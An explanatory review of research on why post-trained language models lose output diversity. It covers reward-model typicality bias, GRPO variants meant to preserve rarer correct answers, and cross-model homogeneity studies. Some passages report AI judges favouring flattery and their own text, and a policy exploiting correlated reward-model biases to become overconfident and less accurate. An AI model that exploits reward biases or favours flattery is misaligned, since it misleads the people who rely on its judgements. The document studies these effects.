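Their training experiments give developers a reason to keep the policy and the reward model in the same family. They started from a Tulu model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reinforcement learning raised the average to about 60 with good reward models from the same family and matching training prompts. With reward models built on Llama 8B Instruct, which scored higher on the reward-model benchmark, the average reached only 54.5 to 56.4. But if the policy and the reward model inherited the same preferences, the reward model is unlikely to correct the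 policy's.

*RewardBench 2* also includes questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." A reward model scores well if it ranks every correct answer above every wrong one and keeps the differences between correct answers small. This comes close to testing an assumption behind much of the theory of mode collapse, that equally good answers get equal rewards. The best reward models scored between about 67 and 91 out of 100, so many still noticeably favour some correct answers. The score doesn't measure whether the favoured colours are the ones people name most often.

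### Reward and likelihood, measured directly

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, took 4,800 responses that 24 language models had written to real users' prompts. They scored the responses with five reward models and measured how probable each response was under ten other language models. The average size of the correlation between reward and probability was between 0.08 and 0.12, depending on the reward model. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in how a reward model ranks responses.

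Some individual correlations were larger, but not the ones that would be expected to be larger if reward models inherited a preference for probable text. The table compares likelihood under a model of the same family and size as the reward model with likelihood under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Reward model | Same family and size | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.27 |
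| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | −0.05 | 0.37 |

All four reward models favoured text that was distinctively probable under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more than text that was distinctively probable under models related to them. This may be because text in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's style was common among the preferred responses in their training data, or because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct happens to assign higher probabilities to better responses.

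These small correlations limit how much reward models could favour a particular language model's style, but they provide almost no evidence of whether reward models have a typicality bias. To isolate each language model's style, Fein and colleagues took each response's likelihood and subtracted the median likelihood under the other nine models. This removes most of what makes text probable under every model, including common words and stock phrases, so a reward model that strongly favours common text could still show no correlation.

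### Language models as judges

Lambert reports that many new RLHF projects use feedback from a language model or a ready-made reward model instead of collecting human preferences. One of the two preference collections that Malik and colleagues used contains 270,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o.

A judge trained on next-token prediction might be expected to favour probable text. In Zhang and colleagues' four additional datasets, GPT-4 preferred the more probable response in 57.5 to 60.2 per cent of UltraFeedback pairs, and human raters preferred it in 56.2 to 60.8 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs. GPT-4 therefore favoured probable text about as much as people did, but the comparison is rough because the two datasets contain different prompts and responses, and the likelihoods came from base models other than GPT-4.

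Language models used as judges also favour their own writing. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) says that GPT-4 is known to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to respond similarly. Low perplexity could explain this, since a model generally assigns high probability to its own text. Another possible explanation is that the judge misses mistakes it would make itself. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare the judge's ratings of its own responses with its ratings of equally probable responses by other writers.

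### Length, lists, jargon and flattery

Reward models also have preferences that don't necessarily involve probability. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) isolated five of them by having a language model rewrite responses to add one trait, such as a list format or flattery, and then rewrite each result to remove it, so that both versions in a pair had been rewritten. Four reward models and three language-model judges chose between the versions, and people judged the same pairs.

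The models preferred the list version in 89.5 per cent of pairs and the wordier version in 60.1 per cent. Across all five traits, they disagreed with the majority of human judges 39.4 per cent of the time. Language-model judges chose flattering responses in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of pairs, while people chose them about half the time.

Some of these preferences may come from the reward models' training data. In a sample of that data, when only one of two responses contained a list, that response was preferred 65.5 per cent of the time. This is a somewhat stronger association than the one with typicality in HelpSteer, where a response one standard deviation more typical than the other was preferred 59 per cent of the time, although the datasets differ.

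Two of the traits suggest opposite conclusions about probable text. Reward models favored vague responses more than people did, and vague claims such as "supports health" are probably common text. But they also favored jargon more than people did. In the paper's example about exercise, "helps maintain healthy blood pressure" becomes "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis", which is surely the rarer phrase. A simple preference for common wording can't explain why reward models favored jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how the traits affected rewards, not how they changed the text's probability, so their results can't show how much of either preference comes from likelihood.

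Length is especially hard to separate from probability. A reward for length pushes the policy towards responses that are less probable as a whole, but it can look like a preference for probable text when probability is measured per token. The direction of the length bias also varies between reward models. Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model favoured long correct answers to school mathematics problems, while several newer ones penalised them, sometimes enough to score a shorter wrong answer higher. Developers had trained the newer models on data chosen to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

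Zhang and colleagues measured likelihood but held only correctness constant, while Bharadwaj and colleagues controlled the text much more tightly but did not measure likelihood. Combining the two approaches would give a cleaner test. Researchers could replace common words with rarer synonyms, keep the length and format fixed, and see whether raters and reward models give the new version lower scores. Because rare words can be harder to understand, they would also need to check that readers found both versions equally clear.

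Even if such a test found a bias, removing it from the reward might not remove it from the policy. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using GRPO and a reward that penalized length. Responses became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Training without the penalty had left its confidence and accuracy unchanged. The reward model's biases were correlated, so suppressing one caused training to reinforce another. A penalty on probable text could have similar side effects, for instance by rewarding jargon.

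### When a program gives the reward

When a program checks only the final answer, the reward doesn't depend on wording, so α is zero. Typicality bias therefore can't explain why a model trained only with such rewards would favour probable text. The bias applies to RLHF, to DPO (which learns from the same kind of preferences), and to any reward that a language model assigns.

The boundary is less sharp in practice. A checker can reject a correct answer in an unexpected format, as Wu and colleagues found. A language model that gives partial credit for steps, like the one Clay and colleagues used, could favour familiar ways of writing them. Many developers also train on preferences before they start RLVR. The policy that generates the rollouts then starts with any typicality bias from the earlier stage, and giving every correct solution the same reward does not directly counteract that bias.

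## Training methods built to remove the preference

Several research groups have changed GRPO, the training data or the prompt to stop models from concentrating on responses that were already likely. If changing one part of training reduces this concentration, that part probably contributed to it, though a strong enough push towards rare responses can also offset a bias that comes from somewhere else.

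Plain GRPO could favour likely responses by reinforcing the most common of several correct responses to a question, or by using its updates on questions the model already answers well. Most of the new methods change the balance either between responses or between questions, which helps to separate the two causes.

### Rewarding rarer correct responses

He and colleagues use the term "rank bias" for GRPO's tendency to reinforce the most probable correct proofs and neglect the rest. To counter it, they devised an "unlikeliness reward", which pays less for a correct proof that the model was already likely to write:

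reward for a correct proof = 1 − 0.25 × (G − rank) ÷ G

G is the number of attempts at the theorem, and the attempts are ranked from most to least probable, starting at 0. With 32 attempts, a correct proof gets a reward of 0.75 if it is the most probable and 0.99 if it is the least probable. A wrong proof still gets 0.

Suppose two of four attempted proofs are correct, and they are the most and the least probable of the four. Plain GRPO gives both an advantage of +1. With the unlikeliness reward, the most probable proof gets +0.77 and the least probable gets +1.21. When nearly every attempt is correct, training can lower the probability of the most probable proof. For example, if 31 of 32 attempts are correct and the least probable one is wrong, the average reward is 0.84. The most probable proof has a negative advantage because its reward is only 0.75.

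He and colleagues trained a theorem-proving model once through 9,600 theorems and counted how many it proved within 32 attempts along the way.

| Training | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| None | 7,707 |
| Plain GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two updates per batch | 8,008 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward and two updates per batch | 8,065 |

On held-out theorems, the model trained with plain GRPO beat the starting model when both models had a few attempts but did worse when both had hundreds. The unlikeliness reward substantially raised the success rate over many attempts and slightly lowered it over one or two.

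With the unlikeliness reward and two updates per batch, training raised the probability of rare correct proofs more often than that of common ones. Extra updates without that reward still favoured common proofs, but they reinforced correct proofs more strongly whether common or rare, so rare proofs also became more likely. A model can therefore solve more problems even while its training favours common proofs.

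In a larger run, the prover trained with the combined method did about as well as the version DeepSeek had trained with GRPO on different theorems. It proved 88.8 per cent of the held-out theorems within 128 attempts, compared with 87.5 per cent for DeepSeek's version. On a standard benchmark, the figures were 50.6 and 51.2 per cent.

Sinha and colleagues make a stronger correction, dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it. In the earlier three-answer example, A and B are correct and start at probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1. Their scaled rewards are 1.67 and 10, and the expected reward is 2. A gradient step of size 1 lowers A's logit by 0.2 and raises B's by 0.8. B's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.25, whereas an ordinary step lowered it slightly. Training settles when A and B each have a probability of 0.5.

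When rewards are unequal, each outcome's probability becomes proportional to its reward, so the average reward is lower than it could be. If one outcome earns 1 and another earns 0.5, the policy produces the worse one a third of the time and averages 0.83.

The GRPO version, IPS-GRPO, estimates an outcome's probability from the share of rollouts in the group that reached it. It sets a minimum value for this share to prevent very large rewards for rare outcomes. Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark where each question has a known, finite set of valid answers, such as all the causal graphs that fit some experimental data. The table shows the share of valid answers that each trained model found.

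| Task | GRPO | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The causal-graph result comes from the best of 15 combinations of group size and minimum share. The other combinations found between 17.6 and 42.2 per cent of the valid graphs. They all beat GRPO, but the size of the gain depends heavily on tuning.

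In a simpler experiment, a policy moved through a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 routes and the other by 7. Under GRPO, the policy found both early in training but ended up going almost only to the one with 35 routes, which suggests that GRPO's problem here isn't a failure to explore. With inverse probability scaling, the policy kept visiting both at similar rates, though it used only a few of the routes to each.

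IPS-GRPO needs outcomes that repeat within a group, and long mathematical solutions rarely repeat word for word. Lochab and colleagues' Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO) instead uses the probability the model gives each correct response. It adds a penalty that grows as the distribution over correct responses becomes less even.

The penalty redistributes the advantage that GRPO gives to the correct rollouts. UCPO divides a fraction, τ, of the total advantage among them in inverse proportion to their probability, and divides the rest equally. If one of two correct rollouts is four times as probable as the other and τ is 0.5, the more probable one gets 0.7 times its usual advantage and the other gets 1.3 times.

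Lochab and colleagues trained three models on about 10,000 competition-style problems and averaged their scores over five mathematics benchmarks. They also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in general, and a pass@k reward, which is given for at least one success in several attempts. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@64.

| Training | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
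|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.8 / 74.8% | 47.4 / 79.7% | 34.1 / 68.4% |
| Entropy bonus | 41.6 / 75.0% | 48.0 / 81.7% | 31.4 / 69.0% |
| Pass@k reward | 35.1 / 77.9% | 42.7 / 79.9% | 28.8 / 71.1% |
| UCPO | 39.7 / 78.3% | 47.6 / 83.3% | 33.9 / 73.2% |

UCPO had the highest pass@64 for all three models. It lowered pass@1 by 2 points for the smallest model and barely lowered it for the other two. The largest gain in pass@64 on a single benchmark, from 43 to 57 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, amounts to four problems.

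The team also measured the share of mathematical expressions in a correct solution that appeared in no other correct solution to the same problem. This averaged 0.182 under GRPO, 0.215 under UCPO and 0.154 with the entropy bonus. Rebalancing the updates among correct solutions therefore made them more varied, while adding randomness everywhere did not. This supports the theory that GRPO's unequal reinforcement of correct responses contributes to the collapse.

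### Giving hard questions more weight

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average of p, the probability of answering a question correctly. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes MaxRL, which aims to maximise the average of log p instead, much as next-token training maximises the log-probability of the correct next token. Doubling p from 0.01 to 0.02 adds as much to log p as doubling it from 0.5 to 1, but adds only a fiftieth as much to p itself.

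The logarithm also has a direct connection to pass@k:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)² ÷ 2 + (1 − p)³ ÷ 3 + …]

Each (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that k attempts all fail, so maximising log p means improving pass@k at every k, with less weight on larger k. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the k = 1 term. MaxRL includes more terms as the number of rollouts per question grows.

The change to GRPO's code takes one line. MaxRL divides each advantage by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. For a group of 16 rollouts, the advantages are:

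| Correct rollouts | GRPO, correct / wrong | MaxRL, correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 / −0.26 | +15 / −1 |
| 8 | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 |
| 15 | +0.26 / −3.87 | +0.07 / −1 |

GRPO gives the same total weight to a question the model nearly always gets right and one it nearly always gets wrong, while MaxRL gives the harder question 15 times as much.

In the earlier example with one right and one wrong answer, exact gradient ascent on log p would raise the right answer's probability from 0.1 per cent to 50 per cent in about 4 steps, compared with about 32 under GRPO's scaling. The groups used in practice are too small to achieve the full speed-up.

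The weighting made a large difference in an image classification experiment, where each picture has one right label. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no meaningful progress from a low starting accuracy, even with many samples per picture. MaxRL, given enough samples, came close to matching standard training with the cross-entropy loss.

The paper compared MaxRL with GRPO by training Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO's pass@1 on four benchmarks. In pass@k at large k, it beat both GRPO and the starting model in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. When a perfect checker picked out correct answers, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as MaxRL to reach the same success rate.

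MaxRL's advantage over GRPO can take time to appear. When a 360-million-parameter model was trained repeatedly on GSM8K, GRPO reached its best pass@1 after about 10 passes through the problems, and MaxRL overtook it only after about 30. MaxRL also works only with pass-or-fail rewards.

MaxRL gives every correct rollout in a group the same advantage, so it doesn't directly address rank bias. Its success suggests that GRPO's losses at large k come partly from how training weights questions, not only from how it treats different solutions to the same question.

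Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, reached a related conclusion about training directly on pass@k. They proved that, with a KL penalty and a pass-or-fail reward, the best policy for pass@k is the same as the best policy for ordinary training with each question's reward multiplied by

k × (1 − p*)ᵏ⁻¹

where p* is the best policy's probability of answering that question correctly. With k = 4, the multiplier is 2.9 if p* is 0.1 and 0.004 if p* is 0.9. Training on pass@k therefore preserves variety mainly by leaving easy questions almost alone. Every correct response to a question has the same multiplier, so their relative odds stay as they were in the reference model.

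The team's method, KAPPO, samples responses from the starting model once to estimate how hard each question is, then adjusts the rewards or the KL penalty to match. This sampling added at most 5 per cent to training time. The team trained an OLMo 3 model and a Qwen3 model on the MATH problems and tested them on AIME 2026. Ordinary training improved first-attempt results the most, and its gains shrank as the number of attempts grew. With k set to 2 or 4, the models usually gained less on the first attempt than with ordinary training but did better over many attempts. A coding experiment, in which the reward was the share of tests passed, showed the same pattern.

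In Lochab and colleagues' comparison, the pass@k reward lowered pass@1 by about 5 to 7 points, and for the 7-billion-parameter R1 model it raised pass@64 by only 0.2 points. They used a different algorithm from KAPPO, so the size of this trade-off may depend on how developers implement the objective.

### Changing the prompt or the data

The simplest remedy is to ask for more than one answer. Zhang and colleagues, who measured typicality bias, proposed "verbalized sampling", a prompt that asks for several responses together with their probabilities. Some of the benefit may come from asking for a list. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that asked for one answer, two answers or as many as possible, but not for probabilities. For each open-ended question, they collected 50 answers, added up the quality scores of the distinct ones and divided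 by the highest possible total. The best single model scored 18.5 per cent when asked for one answer, 19.7 per cent for two and 23.8 per cent for as many as possible.

A list probably helps because the earlier answers are in the context, which makes repeating one improbable. In longer lists, though, the later answers were worse. Prompting also doesn't recover all the variety that post-training removes. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that asking instruction-tuned models for several different stories at once made the stories more varied, but still less varied than those of the base models.

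Springer and colleagues proposed changing the training data instead. They labeled the pretraining text with short tags describing features such as topic, location and characters. During supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to write responses that matched given tags, but the loss excluded the tags, so fine-tuning did not directly train the model to prefer particular tags. When the model answers a prompt, it first writes its own tags and then a response to fit them.

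A 2.5-billion-parameter base model scored 8.56 on a measure of how much its stories varied in features such as setting and genre. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered this to 6.88, while a model trained with tags scored 8.30 after fine-tuning. The two fine-tuned models had almost the same average accuracy on standard benchmarks. Both used the next-token objective, so the loss of variety isn't an inevitable result of that objective. Much of the loss seems to come from fine-tuning the model's choice of content on a narrow set of responses. The experiment didn't include reinforcement learning, which could still narrow the model's choice of tags.

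If narrow data causes the loss, more varied data should reverse it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tested this by fine-tuning four instruction-tuned models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, for three of the models, two independent answers from the same model matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did. After about 3,000 examples, the median ratio was within 10 per cent of the human level for every model and survey. The fourth model started close to the human level, but training on a small dataset raised its ratio to 2.2 on one survey before it recovered with more examples.

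The same paper fine-tuned the models on people's solutions to programming problems. Two of the models had initially written more varied programs than people did, and fine-tuning made their programs less varied. Supervised fine-tuning thus moves the variety of a model's output towards that of its training data, whether it starts out higher or lower. This frequency matching is useful for simulating a survey, but it does not by itself make a model more accurate when a question has one right answer.

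### Errors on improbable answers

These studies measure variety or the number of problems solved. They don't compare accuracy on common and uncommon correct answers, so their successes are weak evidence that the same methods would stop a model from writing "own" when the ciphertext decodes to "owl".

Rebalancing correct responses may not help much, because often only one rollout in a group is correct when the right answer is improbable. The unlikeliness reward might give that rollout 0.9 instead of 1, and IPS-GRPO might give it 5, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels any such multiplier and leaves the rollout's advantage unchanged. UCPO has no other correct rollout to shift advantage from. In this case, all three methods therefore make the same update as plain GRPO, apart from any change to the KL penalty.

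These training methods could still help indirectly. A model may decode a cipher letter by letter less often than it guesses a plausible sentence, but letter-by-letter decoding works on every message. If rebalancing keeps that approach from disappearing during training, the model could later do better on improbable sentences.

MaxRL should have a more direct effect. In a group of 16 with one correct rollout, it gives that rollout an advantage of 15, compared with 3.87 under GRPO. Questions with improbable answers would tend to get this extra weight because a model is likely to get them wrong. But the extra weight goes to any hard question, and it doesn't help on a question if the model never produces the right answer in training.

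McCoy and colleagues suggested avoiding the problem by having a program do the deterministic steps of a task. For example, a language model could write code that shifts each letter by 12 places, and the code would decode an improbable sentence as reliably as a common one. The model would still have to choose the right shift even though code for rot-13 is much more common, copy the message into the program exactly, and report the result without changing it to something more plausible.

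## The text that deployed models write

Whether a model's text is probable depends on the distribution used for comparison, which can be human writing in general, the base model's output or the finished model's own output. The same text can be probable under one of these and improbable under another.

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models from more than twenty developers to pick a word, and they chose "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time. The word is rare in human writing, ranking 113th by frequency in ordinary text among the 122 different words the models gave. It was also improbable under the one large base model that Parikh asked, an OLMo 3.1 model, which never chose it in 199 attempts.

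The other 95 prompts asked for a member of a category, such as a tree or a tool. For 28 of the 96 prompts, a single answer made up at least 80 per cent of responses. "Oak", for example, made up 95 per cent of the answers for a tree. But the favourite answer was also the one most common in text for only 14 prompts. "Potato" is about three times as common in text as "carrot", yet 92 per cent of the 828 answers for a vegetable were "carrot" and only 4 answers were "potato". The favourites averaged 63 per cent of responses, but would have averaged 12 per cent if the models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to word frequency.

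General word frequency therefore explains little of this concentration, but an answer's probability given the question explains more. Parikh took about six leading answers in each category and checked how four base models ranked them. The base models already ranked the finished models' most common answer first in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, compared with 17 per cent expected by chance.

In longer texts, too, rare words can be easy to predict. Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, compared 496 articles written by people with a language model's rewrites of them. The rewrites used longer and rarer words than the originals, but the words were easier to predict from their context.

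### Similar answers from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 longer responses to each of 100 open-ended requests from each of more than 70 models. The requests came from real chatbot conversations. They compared the responses using embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Identical texts have a similarity of 1. Responses from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" to advertise a phone case.

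These scores are hard to interpret unless we know how similar independent answers would be. Responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues offer this only as a reference for the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They paired responses from the original study that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the team sorted the ideas. In the original study, 61 per cent of same-request pairs scored above 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request, but some remains unexplained.

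In the study's main example, Jiang and colleagues had reported that metaphors about time formed two visible groups, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 of the original metaphors in their re-evaluation and found that 90 per cent mentioned a river and only 3 per cent mentioned weaving. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tested.

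People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that only matched the frequencies in human text might also choose a river most of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Parikh avoided this problem by using surveys from around 2004 in which American students listed members of a category, and counting each student's first answer. Across 20 categories, the most common answer made up an average of 69 per cent of the models' answers and 36 per cent of the students'. Only 31 per cent of students named oak first when listing trees. When listing fruits, 14 per cent of students named oranges first, but oranges made up only 3 of the models' 828 answers.

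The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. This is fairly good evidence of amplification relative to human answers, but the two groups did slightly different tasks, and the students' answers may not match the frequencies in the training text.

### Random choices and calibration

When someone asks for a random choice, every valid option should be equally likely, so a skew is easier to identify. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. Valparaíso is surely rarer in text than London or Paris, so this skew, like the one towards "serendipity", isn't simply a preference for common words.

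Raising the temperature often fails to fix such a skew, for two reasons. A model may rank some unsuitable tokens above suitable ones, so any cutoff either includes unsuitable tokens or excludes suitable ones. The paper calls this a failure of order calibration. Even if the model ranks the tokens perfectly, it may give nearly all its probability to a few of the suitable ones, which is a failure of shape calibration.

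Suppose a model has to write a random digit. It ranks all ten digits above every other token, and each token's probability is a fixed fraction of that of the token ranked just above it. To limit the chance of writing something other than a digit to 1 per cent, that fraction has to be about 0.63. The top digit then appears 37 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent. Measured by entropy, the output is only as varied as 5.6 equally likely digits. The loss multiplies with length, so a string of four digits is only as varied as about 1,000 equally likely strings, although 10,000 are possible. A higher temperature would even out the digits but would also produce more non-digits.

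Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed only in shape calibration when asked for a random US state. It ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones but gave most states too little probability. When the sampler was given the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which tokens they were, it could use that number as a cutoff and produce all the states equally often without invalid answers. On harder tasks, such as choosing random numbers whose sum stays below a limit, the ranking was wrong too.

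These results explain how a model's probabilities limit its variety, but not how training produced those probabilities. Banayeeanzade and colleagues leave open whether pretraining, instruction tuning, preference training or safety training is the cause.

### What outside tests cannot see

Outsiders can't compare the training stages of the most widely used models or fully control how those models generate text. Parikh repeated the census with the temperature set to 0, which should make the answers nearly constant. For 47 of the 105 models, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards, the answers varied as much as before, apparently because the services ignored the setting. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of these models' conformity comes from the weights and how much from the sampling.

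Reasoning also made the models' answers more conventional, even on questions that hardly require it. Parikh measured how unusual each model's answers were compared with those of all the other models. The score is in bits, and each extra bit means that the answers were on average half as likely to come from the other models. The 25 models that let users turn reasoning off scored 2.10 bits without it and 1.54 with their usual settings.

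The same weights can also score differently depending on where they run. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning scored 3.57 bits when Parikh ran it directly, at reduced numerical precision, and 1.90 bits through a commercial service. Developers of chatbot products usually put hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message. Parikh sent no system prompt, so the same models may answer differently in those products.

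Comparing related models can sometimes narrow down the cause. DeepSeek v3-0324 scored 1.61 bits and v3.2 scored 3.23, so the newer model's answers were about a third as likely as the older model's to come from other models. Both descend from the same pretrained base, so later training probably caused the difference. But DeepSeek used both continued training and a new reinforcement learning recipe for v3.2, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

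### Where open models lose variety

Open models with published checkpoints allow a more direct test. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 15 tasks. The Think version reasons before it answers, and the Instruct version answers directly. The RL-Zero versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the paper uses embeddings to measure how much the final answers in 16 responses differ in meaning. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained after each stage.

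| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning, which used about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Instruct started from this fine-tuned model and regained some variety by training on responses from more sources, but lost most of that gain in DPO. The range of sources therefore had more effect on when variety was lost than on how much was left at the end.

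RL-Zero's result suggests that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards wasn't the main cause of the loss. But the RL-Zero models also learned less, solving 50 to 61 per cent of GSM8K problems, compared with 93 per cent for Think and 80 per cent for Instruct. Reinforcement learning did narrow some kinds of output. On GSM8K, it reduced Instruct's variety by an amount equal to 37 per cent of the base model's.

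Writing can also become more varied in wording but less varied in meaning. When the models wrote stories, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while the variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Models sometimes lose variety only because they make fewer mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement using only correct responses. In one programming test, less than 10 per cent of the lost variety was among correct solutions, compared with 83 per cent in a test of instruction following. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, taking the majority answer from 16 responses made every model less accurate, because the models' responses tended to converge on the misconception. Amplification does the same damage here as probability sensitivity, since it strengthens a common wrong answer.

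Parikh's one-word test also points to supervised fine-tuning as the stage with the largest effect. OLMo 3.1 32B gave the other models' favourite answer 23 per cent of the time as a base model, 54 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, 58 per cent after DPO and 57 per cent after reinforcement learning. Part of the first increase came from the model learning to answer in one word. To remove that effect, Parikh compared the probabilities of the leading answers directly. The comparison shows that supervised fine-tuning amplified a preference the base model already had. The favourite ranked first in 68 per cent of categories both before and after, but its share of the leading answers' total probability rose from 44 to 58 per cent.

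The same model chose the word "serendipity" 14 per cent of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 7 per cent after DPO and 2 per cent after reinforcement learning. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, but some of those simulate a random-word tool, and "serendipity" is the word the tool returns most often. The model may have learned to choose it from these examples, in which case the cause is next-token training on the fine-tuning data rather than on general web text.

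The stage that removes the most variety also differs between models. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens, as OLMo 2 models wrote stories. In the 7-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning reduced it by 42 per cent and DPO by 21 per cent. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the reductions were 15 and 26 per cent. Research on overused words in scientific English has mostly attributed the overuse to preference training, according to *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (2026). Typicality bias among raters could contribute to the loss of variety in preference training, but it can't explain the loss in supervised fine-tuning.

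### Rare phrases and strange reasoning

Recent models also write phrases that are unusual by human standards. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, collected conversations, coding sessions and essays from nine leading models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. They translated each sentence into Japanese and back to get a paraphrase with roughly the same meaning. Compared with the paraphrases, the original sentences contained more pairs of adjacent words that never occurred in a reference collection of human text. The originals also tended to have more nouns used as verbs, as in "calendar it", and more clauses that left out an optional "that".

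Machine translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording, so even human writing might contain more of the rare word pairs than its paraphrase. But that can't explain the whole result, because for the Llama models and the Olmo 3 base model, these pairs were little or no more frequent in the originals than in the paraphrases. The difference was larger for Olmo Instruct than for the base model, and larger still for Olmo Think, which resembled the leading models.

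All nine models also used more rare word sequences than the human texts in the comparison, which were film subtitles, programming forum posts and student essays. Subtitles and student essays are fairly simple writing, so the gap might have been smaller with professional prose. The results are still strong evidence that post-trained models don't simply favour phrases common in human text.

A model can often use a phrase that is rare in human text. In one coding conversation, Claude Opus 5 wrote four times that it had "verified red" a test. Clark and colleagues compared word sequences with human text, not with the models' own probabilities, so their results are compatible with a strong preference for text to which the finished model assigns high probability.

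They suspect that reinforcement learning rewards compressed language when it scores correctness and limits length. To test this, they used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to describe events in English, with a penalty on longer responses. The model could word each description in two ways, one usually shorter, for example with or without an optional "that". People use both forms, depending on the context, but without a KL penalty, even the weakest length penalty made the model leave out "that" more than 98 per cent of the time in the constructions it trained on. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04 made the shift more gradual.

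Without either penalty, the final share of short versions ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across random seeds. Lochab and colleagues' simulation similarly collapsed onto an arbitrary response. Reinforcement learning can therefore give a model a strong verbal habit that is neither more common in human text nor better rewarded than the alternatives.

The experiment shows that a length penalty can move a model away from human usage, but it doesn't show that such a penalty caused the leading models' style. Leaving out a word may also make the whole sentence more probable, even if the remaining words are harder to predict. More training doesn't inevitably produce the style either. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features.

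Some models' reasoning is stranger than their answers. The evaluation group METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 includes reasoning traces in which plans for writing code contain fragments such as "Now sedation", and empty quotation marks appear where a word should be. The words "illusions" and "overshadow" recur where they make no obvious sense, and OpenAI's earlier model o3 repeats words in a similar way. Such text would be extremely improbable in human writing, but its recurrence suggests that the models assign it a fairly high probability.

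One possible cause is that a reward for the final answer also reinforces any odd words in the reasoning that led to it. OpenAI hasn't published enough about the training to test this explanation. Informal comparisons found nothing similar in the reasoning of DeepSeek and Qwen models, so reinforcement learning doesn't always produce such language.

### New proofs

Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on October 6, along with a formal version in Lean. The conjecture concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard optimisation problems. According to Aaronson, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the conjecture, said the proof contains a completely new construction. A preference for probable text therefore doesn't confine models to arguments people have already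 written.

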